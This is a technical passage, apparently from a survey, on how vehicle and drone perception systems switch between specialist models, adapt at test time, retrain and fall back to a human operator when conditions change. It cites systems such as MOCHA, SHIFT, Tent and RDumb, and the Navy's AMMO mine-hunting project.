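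The measured benefit of switching also depends on the baseline. DeepLabv3+ trained only on clear weather scored 42.0 in snow, lower than any of the four specialists, so even a gate that always chose the wrong specialist would improve on it by at least 7.6 points. In fog, in rain and at night, the wrong specialist also beats the clear-weather model by at least 5.6 points. Comparing a switching system only with a clear-weather model can therefore make both the specialists and the gate look better than they are.

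### Conditions that favour specialists

Limited computing power is the clearest reason to use specialists. Anole's small detectors, chosen by a gate, could match or beat a model that needs six times as many operations. Much of this advantage disappears if a vehicle can run the large model in time. Among small networks tested on ACDC, a well-trained general model beat the specialists, so a tight computing budget is not enough by itself to justify using them.

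A specialised model works best where scenes vary little and recur often. A camera above a car park records the same background every day, and a harbour drone may fly through similar fog most mornings. A delivery drone that crosses new towns benefits less from a model tuned to one place. Rivas and colleagues warn that the more specialised a model is, the harder it is to rely on in an uncontrolled environment. Moving or turning a camera can be enough to create conditions its model was not tuned for.

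Each specialist also needs enough examples of every object it must detect. The camera with a single car in view had 1,000 training images, like the others, but too few were useful for learning to detect cars. A specialist for a rare condition, such as dense fog at night, may likewise have too few examples of pedestrians. A general model can learn what pedestrians look like from images taken in other conditions.

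Different sensors can justify separate models because their data differ in form as well as appearance. In sensor-removal tests by Zhang and colleagues, a camera-only detector far outperformed the standard fusion models when the lidar was missing, but training the fusion models in stages closed that gap. The camera-only detector did better mainly because standard training had not prepared the fusion models for the loss of lidar.

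When the same image needs different labels in different places, specialised models have an advantage that more training images cannot remove. Suppose a road sign means different things in two countries, and 70 percent of a model's images of the sign come from the first. A general model that receives only the image can be right on at most 70 percent of them, while a specialist for each country could be right on all of them. Because the images are identical, the gate would need the vehicle's position to choose between the specialists. Developers could also give the position to the general model, which would remove the specialists' advantage.

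### Larger pretrained models

Larger general models are harder for specialists to beat on accuracy. Leta and colleagues list ACDC scores of 77.3 for Mask2Former, which has 107 million parameters, and 78.4 for ViT-Adapter, which has more than 320 million. The best set of specialists in the 2021 comparison scored 70.9 with a perfect gate. Both larger models date from 2022, and specialists built from the same networks would also improve, so the difference does not measure the value of general training alone.

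Large models also tend to perform better in unfamiliar places. Rivas and colleagues tested detectors on the surveillance cameras before any tuning. The three large detectors scored about as well as, or better than, they had on the everyday photographs of their original benchmark, while two small ones scored 8 and 25 percent lower. Specialising can therefore improve a small model more than a large one.

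None of these comparisons includes a large pretrained vision model from 2025 or 2026. If such a model already handles fog and darkness well, a specialised model can improve on it less, and the remaining reasons to switch are computing power, different sensors and conflicting labels. A developer can test this by tuning the same pretrained model once on all conditions together and once on each condition separately, with the same total number of labelled images.

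A large model can also help create specialists by labelling the images that a small model learns from. Rivas and colleagues did this with one of their large detectors, using no human labels from the cameras. The small specialists became 21 percent more accurate on average than the untuned version. They did worst in scenes where most of the objects were people who appeared small, because the large detector had missed many of them and the specialists learned from its incomplete labels.

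## Choosing the replacement model and making the switch

A car that drives from sunlight into a tunnel may already carry a better model for the dark, but that model helps only if the software notices the change, picks the right model and loads it before the car leaves the tunnel. In *Responsive DNN Adaptation for Video Analytics against Environment Shift*, Zhao and Wu (2025) built MOCHA, a system that performs all of these steps for vehicle cameras, and measured how long they take.

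### One switch, from alarm to recovery

In MOCHA, a small computer in the vehicle runs one specialist at a time, and a cloud server stores the full collection. In most tests the two communicated at 10 megabits a second, and a typical specialist was a 14-megabyte object detector.

The vehicle's computer calculates a Mahalanobis distance for each frame and reverses its sign, so a higher score means a more familiar image. It averages the scores over a window and raises an alarm if the average is below

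mean + k · standard deviation.

A larger k makes the monitor more sensitive. Zhao and Wu chose a k of 0.4, which puts the limit above the mean, so even ordinary windows can trigger an alarm. At 0.4 and above, the monitor flagged more than 95 percent of real changes, but the share of alarms that were real fell to about 10 percent as k rose.

The cloud server identifies false alarms. The vehicle uploads a few frames, and a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, describes the place, weather and time of day in three words, such as "highway, snowy, daytime". This takes about half a second per image on a powerful desktop GPU. If the conditions have not changed, the vehicle keeps its current perception model, so a false alarm causes a short upload instead of a wrong switch.

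If conditions have changed, the software looks for the nearest stored model. MOCHA arranges its specialist models in a tree with one level for each attribute, and measures the distance between two conditions as the number of steps along the branches. If the levels are time, weather and place, a clear daytime street is two steps from a clear daytime motorway, four from a rainy daytime street and six from a clear street at night. The attribute that affects accuracy most is at the top, so a difference in that attribute adds the most distance. In a test on driving video, specialists from more distant conditions were less accurate, and the average correlation between distance and accuracy was stronger than −0.82.

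The vehicle keeps three specialist models in a cache and can load one in 0.47 seconds. If the best match is not in the cache, the vehicle loads the closest of the three and fetches the best one from the cloud. The fetch takes 22.8 seconds, and sending 14 megabytes over the link takes about 11 of those. After a switch, the vehicle keeps the previous model in the cache, because a car that enters a tunnel soon leaves it. It also downloads the specialist for the most similar conditions.

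Zhao and Wu compared MOCHA with three other adaptive systems on driving clips joined so that conditions changed at known times. While the systems were recovering from a change, MOCHA's accuracy was up to 6.8 percent higher in object detection, 4.2 percent in classification and 3.8 percent in segmentation. It first responded up to 35.5 times sooner than the next fastest system. Without the cache, a switch took 15.2 seconds on average, and accuracy fell by up to 13 percent when conditions changed often.

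The response times start at the alarm, so they exclude the time taken to detect the change. MOCHA's advantage was also smaller on the researchers' continuous recordings, which contain smaller changes than the joined clips. A more serious weakness is that the vehicle needs the server to identify its new conditions, and it may well lose its connection in a tunnel. A map or a light sensor could identify the tunnel without a connection.

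A good enough general model would make the whole procedure unnecessary. *DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared MOCHA and three similar systems with DINOv3-S, a compact model pretrained on about 1.7 billion images and left unchanged throughout. DINOv3-S classified 88.8 percent of the objects in driving video correctly, beat the other systems by up to 16 percent and used 47 to 89 percent less GPU time. However, MOCHA's cloud tasks ran on the same local server as everything else, without the extra computing power it was designed to use. The high average for DINOv3-S also hides a weakness on rare objects, since it labelled 41 percent of trucks as cars.

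### Ways of choosing a model

Labels such as "night" or "rain" let engineers check the choice of model easily, and MOCHA can add a specialist by adding a branch to its tree. But Anole found that human labels may not match the differences that matter to a network.

ODIN, one of the systems in the MOCHA comparison, uses learned clusters instead. A network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the software picks the specialist whose cluster centre is nearest. ODIN selected models quickly but recovered less accuracy, which Zhao and Wu attribute to the way its network represents images.

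A third option is to train a gate to choose the model. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hierarchically Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Robust Traffic Sign Recognition in Complex Driving Scenarios*. They used labelled scenes to train a gate that chooses among three traffic-sign detectors, one each for clear nearby signs, small distant signs and bad weather. The gate uses hard routing, so only the detector with the highest probability runs. The system needed 39 percent less computation than one general detector, because the detector for clear scenes is small. The researchers also added random noise to the gate's outputs to test how much its mistakes would harm performance.

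| Choice of detector | Gate accuracy | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 100% | 77.2 |
| Gate without noise | 99.2% | 76.8 |
| Gate with moderate noise | 86.5% | 72.9 |
| Gate with strong noise | 63.7% | 68.1 |
| One general detector | no gate | 74.5 |

Linear interpolation between the measured points gives a break-even accuracy of about 92 percent. The gate may not reach that accuracy on the road, because the rain, snow and fog in its images were artificial. Its images of clear scenes and small signs also came from two different collections, and it may have learned to tell the collections apart. A small sign in fog belongs to two scene types at once, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

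A gate can also compare images with text. In *C2FXNet* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns descriptions of fog, darkness and clear weather into lists of numbers, and the gate weights three specialist branches of one detector by how well the image matches each description. The design allows soft routing, but the tested version used only the best-matching branch. It scored 63.7 on real fog and 71.1 on real dark images, compared with 62.0 and 69.2 for the same detector without a gate or specialists. A version without the text descriptions scored 58.9 in fog, so a poor gate gave worse results than no gate. Soft routing between whole models takes more computation than between branches, because every model with a weight above zero has to run on every frame.

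The most direct method is to test a model on a few recent labelled images. RECL, another system in the MOCHA comparison, ranks its specialists with a gate and then tests the choice on labelled images. MOCHA tests its choice after the switch, using labels from a large model in the cloud, and starts to adjust the specialist's weights if its precision is below 35 percent. Small trials can favour the wrong model. If one model is right on 80 percent of images and another on 70 percent, and their errors are independent, a trial on 50 images selects the better model only about 88 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent for a trial on 200 images. Neighbouring video frames provide less information than independent images, so a real trial needs more of them.

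A device with no labels can use the current model's confidence to predict how well other models would perform. *Context-aware Multi-Model Object Detection for Diversely Heterogeneous Compute Systems* (Davis, 2024) describes SHIFT, a system that does this while using a camera to follow a drone. Before deployment, eight detectors process the same labelled images, and the software records which confidence levels occur together across detectors and how accurate each detector is at each level. If the current detector reports a confidence of 0.53, the software can look up the expected accuracy of the other seven. It considers a switch only when the similarity between successive frames, multiplied by the current confidence, falls below a limit. It then averages the predicted accuracies over 30 frames and weighs them against energy use and speed.

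SHIFT switched models 42 times on average in the test videos, while a hypothetical system that always knew the most accurate detector switched 409 times. Compared with running the best detector on the GPU all the time, SHIFT used 7.5 times less energy and was 2.8 times faster, and the share of successful frames fell only from 74.1 to 72.2 percent. But a detector that misses an object can also prevent the switch to one that would find it. In one video, SHIFT stopped finding the drone after about frame 450 because the current detector's confidence scores indicated that no drone was there.

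### When a switch is worth making

A better model is not worth loading if the conditions will soon change back. Let g be its lead over the current model, in points of accuracy, T the time left in the new environment when the system decides, and D the delay before the new model runs. Let q be the chance of choosing a wrong model, h the number of points by which that model would be worse than the current one, and C the other costs of the transition. A switch is worthwhile if

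g · (T − D) > C + q · (g + h) · (T − D).

The left side is the gain from a correct choice. The last term is the expected loss from a wrong choice, which misses that gain and does extra harm.

Suppose a car takes 60 seconds to drive through a tunnel, and the monitor takes 5 seconds to raise and confirm an alarm, so T is 55 seconds. In the tunnel, the tunnel specialist detects 60 percent of vehicles and the daylight model detects 40 percent, so g is 20 points. The chance of choosing a wrong model is 10 percent, and a wrong model would be 15 points worse than the daylight model. The average gain is 0.9 · 20 − 0.1 · 15 = 16.5 points for each second of use. After the tunnel, the car keeps using the specialist for about 5.5 seconds before switching back. If the specialist is 20 points worse than the daylight model in sunlight, C is 110 point-seconds. The table shows the results for this case with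 MOCHA's delays.

| Source of the new model | Delay | Use inside the tunnel | Net gain in point-seconds | Shortest tunnel worth a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache in the vehicle | 0.47 s | 54.5 s | 790 | 12 s |
| Cloud | 22.8 s | 32.2 s | 420 | 34 s |
| Retraining | 160 s | none | none | 172 s |

A retrained model would arrive 105 seconds after the car left the tunnel. If the specialist model has to be downloaded from the cloud, a cached night model can help until it arrives. With a 12-point lead over the daylight model, the night model would add about 270 point-seconds in that time.

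The result depends heavily on the size of the lead. A lead of 2 points is closer to those of the few specialists that beat a general model on ACDC and BDD100K. With that lead, the average gain is 0.3 points a second, and even the cached specialist would gain only 16 point-seconds in the tunnel, far less than the transition loses.

The time left is often uncertain, because a map shows the length of a tunnel but not of a fog bank. The rule then uses the average time the new model would run after the delay, counting zero whenever the conditions end before the delay does. If the time left averages 55 seconds and follows an exponential distribution, a model from the cloud would run for an average of 36 seconds and a retrained one for 3 seconds.

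Loading times also vary between systems. *DS-Net* (2026), which splits a network's work between a device and the cloud, reports that switching between separately stored versions can take more than 10 seconds on small computers like MOCHA's. Switching between versions that share weights is almost instant. The three traffic-sign detectors stay in GPU memory, which avoids the loading delay but takes up space that a small device may not have.

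### Switching back and forth near a boundary

At the edge of a fog bank, a drone's fog score may hover around the limit for switching models. If the software makes one decision a second and noise is equally likely to push the score above or below the limit, the drone changes models about 30 times a minute. Each change repeats the overhead of the transition, and if models take a long time to load, the right one might hardly run at all.

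The usual remedy is hysteresis, or using two thresholds. The drone might switch to the fog model when the score rises above 0.6 and back only when it falls below 0.4. If the true score is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, each threshold is two standard deviations away. The chance of a change at each decision drops to 2.3 percent, which gives about 1.4 changes a minute. *Eureka* (2026), a paper on software agents, applies the same reasoning to a switching rule based on estimated costs and remaining time, because noise in those estimates can also cause oscillation. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a gap between the thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches. If the score can change by at most 0.1 a second, it takes at least two seconds to cross a gap of 0.2. A noisy score can jump the gap in one frame,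 so the software should smooth it first.

Another remedy is to set a minimum stay directly. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) derives how long it has to be for a system that switches between controllers. Suppose a switch can magnify an existing error by a factor of up to κ, after which the error shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step. After τ steps, the error is at most κ · ρ^τ times its original size, so it has shrunk overall if

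τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

If κ is 4 and ρ is 0.8, the minimum stay is 7 steps. Errors could build up from one switch to the next if the stay is shorter, even when each controller works well alone. The proof does not cover perception models, but a tracker that needs several frames to settle after each switch has a similar problem.

The system in *RAMS* (Khemani, Leri and colleagues, 2026) chooses among a small, a medium and a large detector according to how busy the processor is. It requires agreement over time instead, switching only after three consecutive readings indicate that it should. At ten readings a second, this takes about 0.3 seconds. If each reading has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of three wrong readings in a row is 0.1 percent.

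The safety versions of RAMS also avoid the smallest detector for half a second after detecting a pedestrian or cyclist. This protection works only if the detector in use detects the person, and the smallest one misses the people in 76 percent of the frames that contain them. A system already using that detector will usually get no signal to switch to a better one, much like SHIFT when it lost the drone.

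All these remedies delay necessary switches as well as needless ones, so a minimum stay should never block a change to the fallback. Running both models in parallel near the boundary avoids some of the delay, because the second model's output is ready when the software switches. A soft gate can also blend the two outputs, as in the pair of day and night detectors.

### What has to carry over to the new model

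A tracker links the detections of an object from frame to frame and estimates its speed. If a drone's fog model places cars 0.3 metres nearer than its ordinary model does, then at 10 frames a second the tracker would calculate a false speed of 3 metres a second towards the drone when the models switch. Deleting all tracks at the switch would avoid this error, but the tracker would then need several frames to estimate speeds again. It is better to store the tracks separately from the models, run both models for a few frames to measure the offset, and give new positions less weight until the tracks settle.

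Confidence scores cause a similar problem because, as Davis notes, they are not consistent across detector designs. If the ordinary model gives a typical car a score of 0.7 and the fog model gives it 0.4, a planner that ignores detections scored below 0.5 will stop responding to the car when the system switches to the fog model. Developers can prevent this by calibrating each model on labelled images from its own conditions.

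The monitor has to change with the model. Different networks produce different features, so the old model's feature averages and covariances don't apply to the new one. MOCHA records these values for each specialist at the end of its training. A CUSUM monitor also has to restart from zero with the new model's reference scores. Otherwise it could raise an alarm right after the switch and send the system back to the old model.

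Zhao and Wu, Davis, and Khemani and colleagues all scored their detectors frame by frame, so their results do not include the effect of lost or distorted tracks.

### A safe default

Neasamoni Santhi, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHES*, solved the switching problem for mobile-phone base stations, where deadlines are much tighter than in perception. A base station must estimate how the radio channel has distorted the signal for every half-millisecond slot. A conventional formula takes about 5 microseconds, while a neural network takes about 432 but raises the data rate by 5 percent in good conditions and 7 percent under interference.

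ARCHES uses the conventional formula at start-up and whenever the program that makes the switching decisions fails. The station can therefore keep working without the neural network or that program. A decision made during one slot takes effect at the start of the next, so no slot mixes the two results. Later processing stages need no changes because the chosen result always goes to the same place in memory. The loop from measurement to switch takes about 140 microseconds.

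In the system's concurrent mode, both methods process every slot, so a switch causes no gap and engineers can compare their results. In selected-only mode, only the chosen method runs, which saves power but delays a switch by at least one slot. In good conditions, the neural network alone drew 15.8 watts more than the formula, but the switching tests did not save that power because they used concurrent mode.

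A drone could also switch only between frames and return to a default model if its gate fails, but running two models all the time would take a lot of computing power. MOCHA's detector took 181 milliseconds per image on the vehicle's computer, so running two in turn would cut the rate from 5.5 images a second to fewer than 3. The drone could reduce that load by running the second model only when a switch looks likely. A trustworthy default is harder to provide because a general detector, unlike the base station's well-understood formula, is another neural network and may fail in the same fog as the specialists.

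### When no stored model fits

A search for a replacement can fail because no stored conditions are close to the new ones, or because the chosen model does badly in a trial. SHIFT picks a model even when no detector meets its accuracy target. It then chooses among all of them and still gives weight to energy and speed, so it may pick a fast, inaccurate detector in the hardest scenes. For a drone that has to avoid people, giving no answer would be safer.

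*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses two thresholds to decide when a classifier should abstain. It scores each possible label y as −log p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability for y, so less likely labels score higher. The first threshold is set using labelled calibration images. The model outputs every label that scores below it, and this set contains the true label at least 90 percent of the time, as long as new images resemble the calibration images. The second threshold is the score that best separates reliable from unreliable predictions in the calibration data, and the model abstains if its prediction scores above it. With natural logarithms, for example, a first threshold of 2.3 would include labels with a probability above about 10 percent, and a second threshold of 0.7 would make the model abstain when its most likely label has a probability below about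 50 percent.

In tests with artificial rain, fog, snow and blur, abstention rates ranged from 13.5 percent for mildly degraded lidar shapes to 63.4 percent for photographs in heavy rain. Much of that range reflects differences between the tasks, since the baseline rate for the photographs was already about 50 percent. On a collection of small photographs, heavier motion blur raised the abstention rate from 27 to 58 percent and lowered the share of label sets that contained the true label from 92.3 to 77.2 percent. The 90 percent guarantee thus failed in the kind of conditions that call for a fallback. Abstention also cannot help with a missed object, because the detector produces no label for it.

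A vehicle that often receives no answer can slow down until it is able to stop within the distance at which it still detects obstacles reliably. If that distance is d, the reaction time t and the braking deceleration a, the highest safe speed for a stationary obstacle is

v = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the highest speed that allows a stop within the detection distance d is 13.6 metres per second when d is 30 metres, and 7.2 metres per second when d is 10 metres. But this calculation requires a value of d for the present conditions, and the system may have no data from which to estimate it.

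A simpler system with a proven error rate is another fallback. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, made a robot more cautious by enlarging the boxes around detected obstacles. In each of about 400 environments with known obstacles, they found the smallest margin that made the boxes cover every obstacle from all the viewpoints they checked. They then chose a margin large enough for nearly all the environments and combined it with a planner that rejects unsafe movements. This limits the rate of collisions in new environments to a level the user sets. In tests with chairs as obstacles, the method was up to 40 percent safer than the alternatives, though the robot completed somewhat fewer tasks.

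The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles in environments like those used for calibration. A drone would need calibration data from fog before it could rely on enlarged boxes there. Without that data, it has to stop, land or hand control to a person, and a handover works only if the alert comes early enough.

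## Adapting or retraining the model instead of switching

When no stored model fits the new conditions, the system can change the model it has. In test-time adaptation, the running model adjusts some of its weights using unlabelled images as they arrive. In retraining, engineers collect images of the new conditions, label them and train a new version. Adaptation can start within seconds but has no correct labels to learn from.

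### Learning from the model's own predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method that many later ones build on. It changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature inside the network. Such a layer turns a feature value x into

g · (x − μ) / σ + b,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and g and b are a scale and a shift learned in training. A network normally keeps the μ and σ of its training data. Tent recalculates them for each new batch of images, then adjusts g and b to lower the entropy of the predictions,

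H = −(p(1) · ln p(1) + … + p(K) · ln p(K)).

Entropy is low when the model is confident. Class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.03, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39. Only the scales and shifts change, and they make up less than 1 percent of the weights. *MixTTA* (2026) explains freezing the rest as a guard against overfitting and collapse. Tent never did better than the original model when Wang and colleagues let it change every weight.

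Recalculating μ and σ can help in fog, for example. If everything in view is equally far away, fog multiplies the image's contrast by one factor and adds a constant brightness. Subtracting the new mean and dividing by the new standard deviation cancels both effects. The correction is only partial in real scenes because objects are at different distances and fog changes deeper features in more complex ways.

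Lowering the entropy can help because confident predictions tend to be right more often than unsure ones, even on damaged images. All the images in a batch share the same g and b, so if most predictions are right, changing g and b to make the predictions more confident can also correct some of the wrong ones.

On small photographs with severe artificial damage, Tent cut the error from 40.8 to 14.3 percent. Recalculating μ and σ alone cut it to 17.3 percent, so recalculation accounted for most of the improvement. A segmentation model trained on video-game streets scored 28.8 on real streets, 31.4 after recalculation and 35.8 with Tent. In both tests, the model adapted to the test images before the researchers scored it on them, but a drone cannot adapt to images before it has to interpret them. In a larger test where the model adapted while processing the images, Tent's error was 44.0 percent,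 compared with 49.9 percent for recalculation alone.

Tent also had failures from the start. On house numbers, it raised the error of a model trained on handwritten digits from 71.3 to 79.8 percent. It brought no improvement on two sets of ordinary photographs that differed from the training data only in when and how researchers collected them.

### Confident errors and one-sided streams

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "car" and "empty", and z is the logit for "car" minus the logit for "empty". If p is the probability of "car", the slope of the entropy is

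dH/dz = −z · p · (1 − p).

A step that lowers the entropy therefore raises z when z is positive and lowers z when z is negative. This makes the model more confident in its leading label, whether that label is right or wrong. If the model gives a car in fog a 60 percent chance of being empty ground, the update raises that probability.

Correct predictions can outweigh such errors while they make up most of a batch. Once they do not, each update makes the predictions on the next batch worse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes the end state as model collapse, in which the model assigns every image to one of a few classes. Minimizing entropy does not prevent this, because a model that labels everything "empty" with full confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

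Recalculating normalization statistics on a stream dominated by one class can cause errors even before any weights change. Suppose a feature is about +1 for cars and −1 for empty ground, and the training images contain equal numbers of each, so its mean is 0. Over a full car park, every image contains a car, so the recalculated mean is about 1. Subtracting it puts every car at about 0, halfway between the two classes, and dividing by the standard deviation, which is now small, magnifies the noise. Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images, so their batches contained a mix of classes, which a drone's video often lacks.

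### Resetting the model at intervals

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested how adaptation holds up over long runs. They built streams of 7.5 million photographs with two kinds of artificial damage at a time, one fading as the other grew, and kept each stream's difficulty constant. They counted a model as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the original, unchanged model.

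Their own method, RDumb, adapts the model and restores its original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Between resets it works like ETA, a version of Tent that skips uncertain or repetitive predictions. EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of the model and restores 0.1 percent of the weights at every step. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50 network in percent. The shorter test had 750,000 images.

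| Method | Shorter test | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recalculating μ and σ only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

The shorter test did not show that CoTTA and ETA eventually collapse. Recalculation alone never collapsed, because it starts afresh with each batch and so accumulates no errors. On the long streams it beat every learning method in the table except EATA and RDumb. EATA's penalty worked with this network but not with a vision transformer. On the medium streams, that transformer scored 38.5 with EATA, 42.0 unchanged and 50.2 with RDumb. Resetting can also do worse than leaving the model unchanged. On the hard streams, another transformer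 scored 8.0 with RDumb and 9.3 unchanged.

Resetting works because the model adapts quickly and loses accuracy slowly. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had improved, so a reset lowers accuracy only briefly. In the tuning test, accuracy was similar with resets every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 batches (46.0, 46.7 and 46.4 percent), but fell to 42.1 percent with resets every 125.

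A drone recording 10 frames a second needs 21 minutes to collect 12,500 images, and its neighbouring frames are far more alike than the separate photographs in these tests. The drone might leave the fog before it gets the full benefit of adaptation.

Later work has mostly targeted the fixed reset schedule. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports lower error than RDumb at every reset interval it tried, including one that matched the changes of condition exactly. Lim and colleagues object that accuracy drops after each full reset because the model loses everything it has learned. Their method resets only when predictions concentrate on a few classes. It averages the logits over a batch, converts them to probabilities with softmax and computes the negative entropy, C = −H. With ten classes, C ranges from −2.3 when the probabilities are equal to 0 when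 one class has all the probability. If C rises above its moving average, the software resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The further C has risen, the more layers it resets. On the hard streams, the method improved on the best earlier result by 44 percent in relative terms, but RDumb's ResNet-50 got fewer than one image in ten right on that test. The method could also reset needlessly when a drone arrives over a full car park, since predictions would concentrate on cars even if all of them were correct.

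*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found the same long-run decline both under other kinds of shift and in newer methods that learn from a slowly changing copy of the model, which should in theory prevent the decline. The paper's remedy needs no reset interval but performs only about as well as RDumb, a method from three years earlier that restores the original weights at intervals.

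### Monitoring a model that changes

Adapting the model can make the monitor's results misleading. Wang and colleagues found that recalculating μ and σ moved the features of damaged images back towards those of clean ones, so a window test on these features could miss the fog. Tent's full update moved the features further from the clean ones even as it reduced the error, so the same test could raise an alarm when the model had improved.

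Confidence also becomes a worse guide to accuracy, because entropy minimisation raises it directly. If average confidence climbs from 0.70 to 0.95 while accuracy falls from 65 to 40 percent, a monitor based on softmax scores reports that the images have become more familiar. The size of the weights gives no early warning either, since Press and colleagues saw it grow sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

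The simplest remedy is to run the monitor on a frozen copy of the original network, though the system must then process each image twice. The frozen copy's features still match the stored reference set, so the monitor can detect a changed environment. Lim and colleagues also use the frozen copy to count how often the original and adapted models disagree, but one cannot tell from that count which model is right.

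To detect when an adapted model has become harmful, *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends sequential risk monitoring to models that keep changing and have no test labels. It treats adaptation as a temporary measure, and its alarm is meant to signal when operators must take the model offline and retrain it. Like every estimate made without labels, its risk estimate needs assumptions linking the model's outputs to its errors. Testing the model on a few hundred labelled images stored on the drone would be a more direct check for collapse, but only for the conditions in those images.

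### Retraining and release

Engineers can rarely label every image, so retraining starts with choosing which ones to label. Images on which the model's confidence is low, or on which two models disagree, are more likely to contain errors than random ones. Engineers can also add confident mistakes that they find with the radar or by tracing objects back through the video. They need a separate random sample for testing. Each flight should go entirely into training or entirely into testing, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

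A network trained further on fog alone may lose accuracy in clear air, since the same weights serve both. Mixing the old training images with the new ones is the simplest protection, and it worked for HRNet on ACDC. If the old images are no longer available, engineers can add a penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σ F(i) · (θ(i) − θ_old(i))², over all weights i.

Here θ(i) is the new value of a weight, θ_old(i) is its old value, and F(i) estimates how strongly the model's earlier predictions depended on it. The penalty keeps weights with a large F(i) close to their old values and leaves the others free to change. Lim and colleagues use a penalty of this form to recover knowledge that a reset has erased.

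Before release, engineers should compare the old and new models on the same labelled images, separately for each condition and type of object. Suppose that on 1,000 clear-air images, the new model corrects 30 of the old one's mistakes but makes 50 new ones, so its accuracy is 2 points lower. If the two models were equally good in clear air, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 percent of the time. The clear-air loss is therefore probably real, even if the new model is much better in fog.

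The next step is to run the new model on a few drones without letting it control anything. Sending an untried update to the whole fleet would risk every drone failing in the same way. Engineers also need to keep the old model together with its confidence thresholds and its monitor's reference data, because nobody has tested the old weights with new thresholds. Going back to the old model brings back its weakness in fog, so engineers must also restore the old limits on where the drone may fly.

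### Update times in the US Navy's mine-hunting drones

Project AMMO, run by the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, updates the models that underwater drones use to detect mines. In Taylor (2024), *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, the unit's director, Doug Beck, says that operators used to take the software out of the vehicle and mail it to engineers, who returned it six months later. The new tools cut this to one or two weeks, and to six days in an exercise with the Australians. Edwards, in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, cites the unit's figure of a 97 percent reduction in an exercise in autumn 2023. That reduction would shorten six months to about five and a half days, which is consistent with the six days in Taylor's article.

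Some of the saving came from delivery rather than faster training. According to a 2024 Bloomberg report on the shipping news site gCaptain, the Navy now sends new models to the drones remotely when they surface. The project's leader, Major Nick Ksiazek, said the models need frequent retraining because objects look different against sand, rock and debris. Sailors still review the images before clearing an area.

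In April 2026 the Navy awarded one of the project's suppliers, Domino Data Lab, a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) describes software that tracks how well the models perform in the field, identifies failures and sends out corrections. The company says drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz within a week. That estimate measures how fast the Navy can deliver an update, not how many more mines the updated model finds.

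### Switching, adapting and retraining compared

| | Switching | Adapting | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 to 23 seconds in MOCHA | Starts with the first batch; about 200 batches to reach best accuracy with ETA | Under three minutes for a small model in MOCHA; about a week in AMMO |
| Labels from the new environment | None | None | Needed, from people or a larger model |
| Checking | Each model before deployment | The update procedure in advance, but not the resulting weights | Each new version before release |
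| Wholly new environment | The nearest stored model may be poor | Accuracy may rise or collapse | Best prospects, once there are enough labelled images |

A fixed specialist model is easier to certify because it flies with the same weights that engineers tested. An adapting model's weights depend on every image it has processed since the last reset and on the order of those images, so two drones with the same software can respond differently to the same scene. Accident investigators would need a record of the weights at the time of the accident or of the whole image stream that produced them.

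An adapting classifier also takes far more data to test than a fixed one. To show with 95 percent confidence that failures occur in fewer than one trial in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For a fixed classifier, a trial can be a single image. For an adapting classifier, a trial that tests for collapse has to be a whole stream. With RDumb's resets, each stream has 64,000 images, so 3,000 trials need 192 million images. Without resets, a stream has no set end, and a test of any length might stop just before a collapse.

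Adaptation makes the most sense when all the stored models do badly and labels are days away. On the medium streams, RDumb raised the original model's accuracy from 17.3 to 38.9 percent without labels, but more than six in ten answers were still wrong. A drone surveying crops could carry on with such a model and have people correct its map later, while its images go to the engineers for retraining, but a drone that has to avoid people would still need to land. Where the training data are varied enough, recalculating only μ and σ is a more cautious choice because its errors do not build up from one batch to the next. The drone would still have to turn off this recalculation over that full car park.

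## Warning a single operator in time to act

When neither a stored model nor an adapted one works in the new conditions, many vehicles fall back on a person. A driver or drone pilot can prevent a collision only if the alert leaves enough time to understand the situation and act.

### The time budget

Suppose a car is driving at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) towards a cloud of dust that hides a stationary vehicle. The time budget starts when the dust begins to obscure the cameras' view. The table divides the first five seconds into steps, with assumed times for the software and a typical time for the driver.

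| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises that its view is degraded | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| It decides that the driver must take over | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| It issues the alert | 0.3 s | 9 m |
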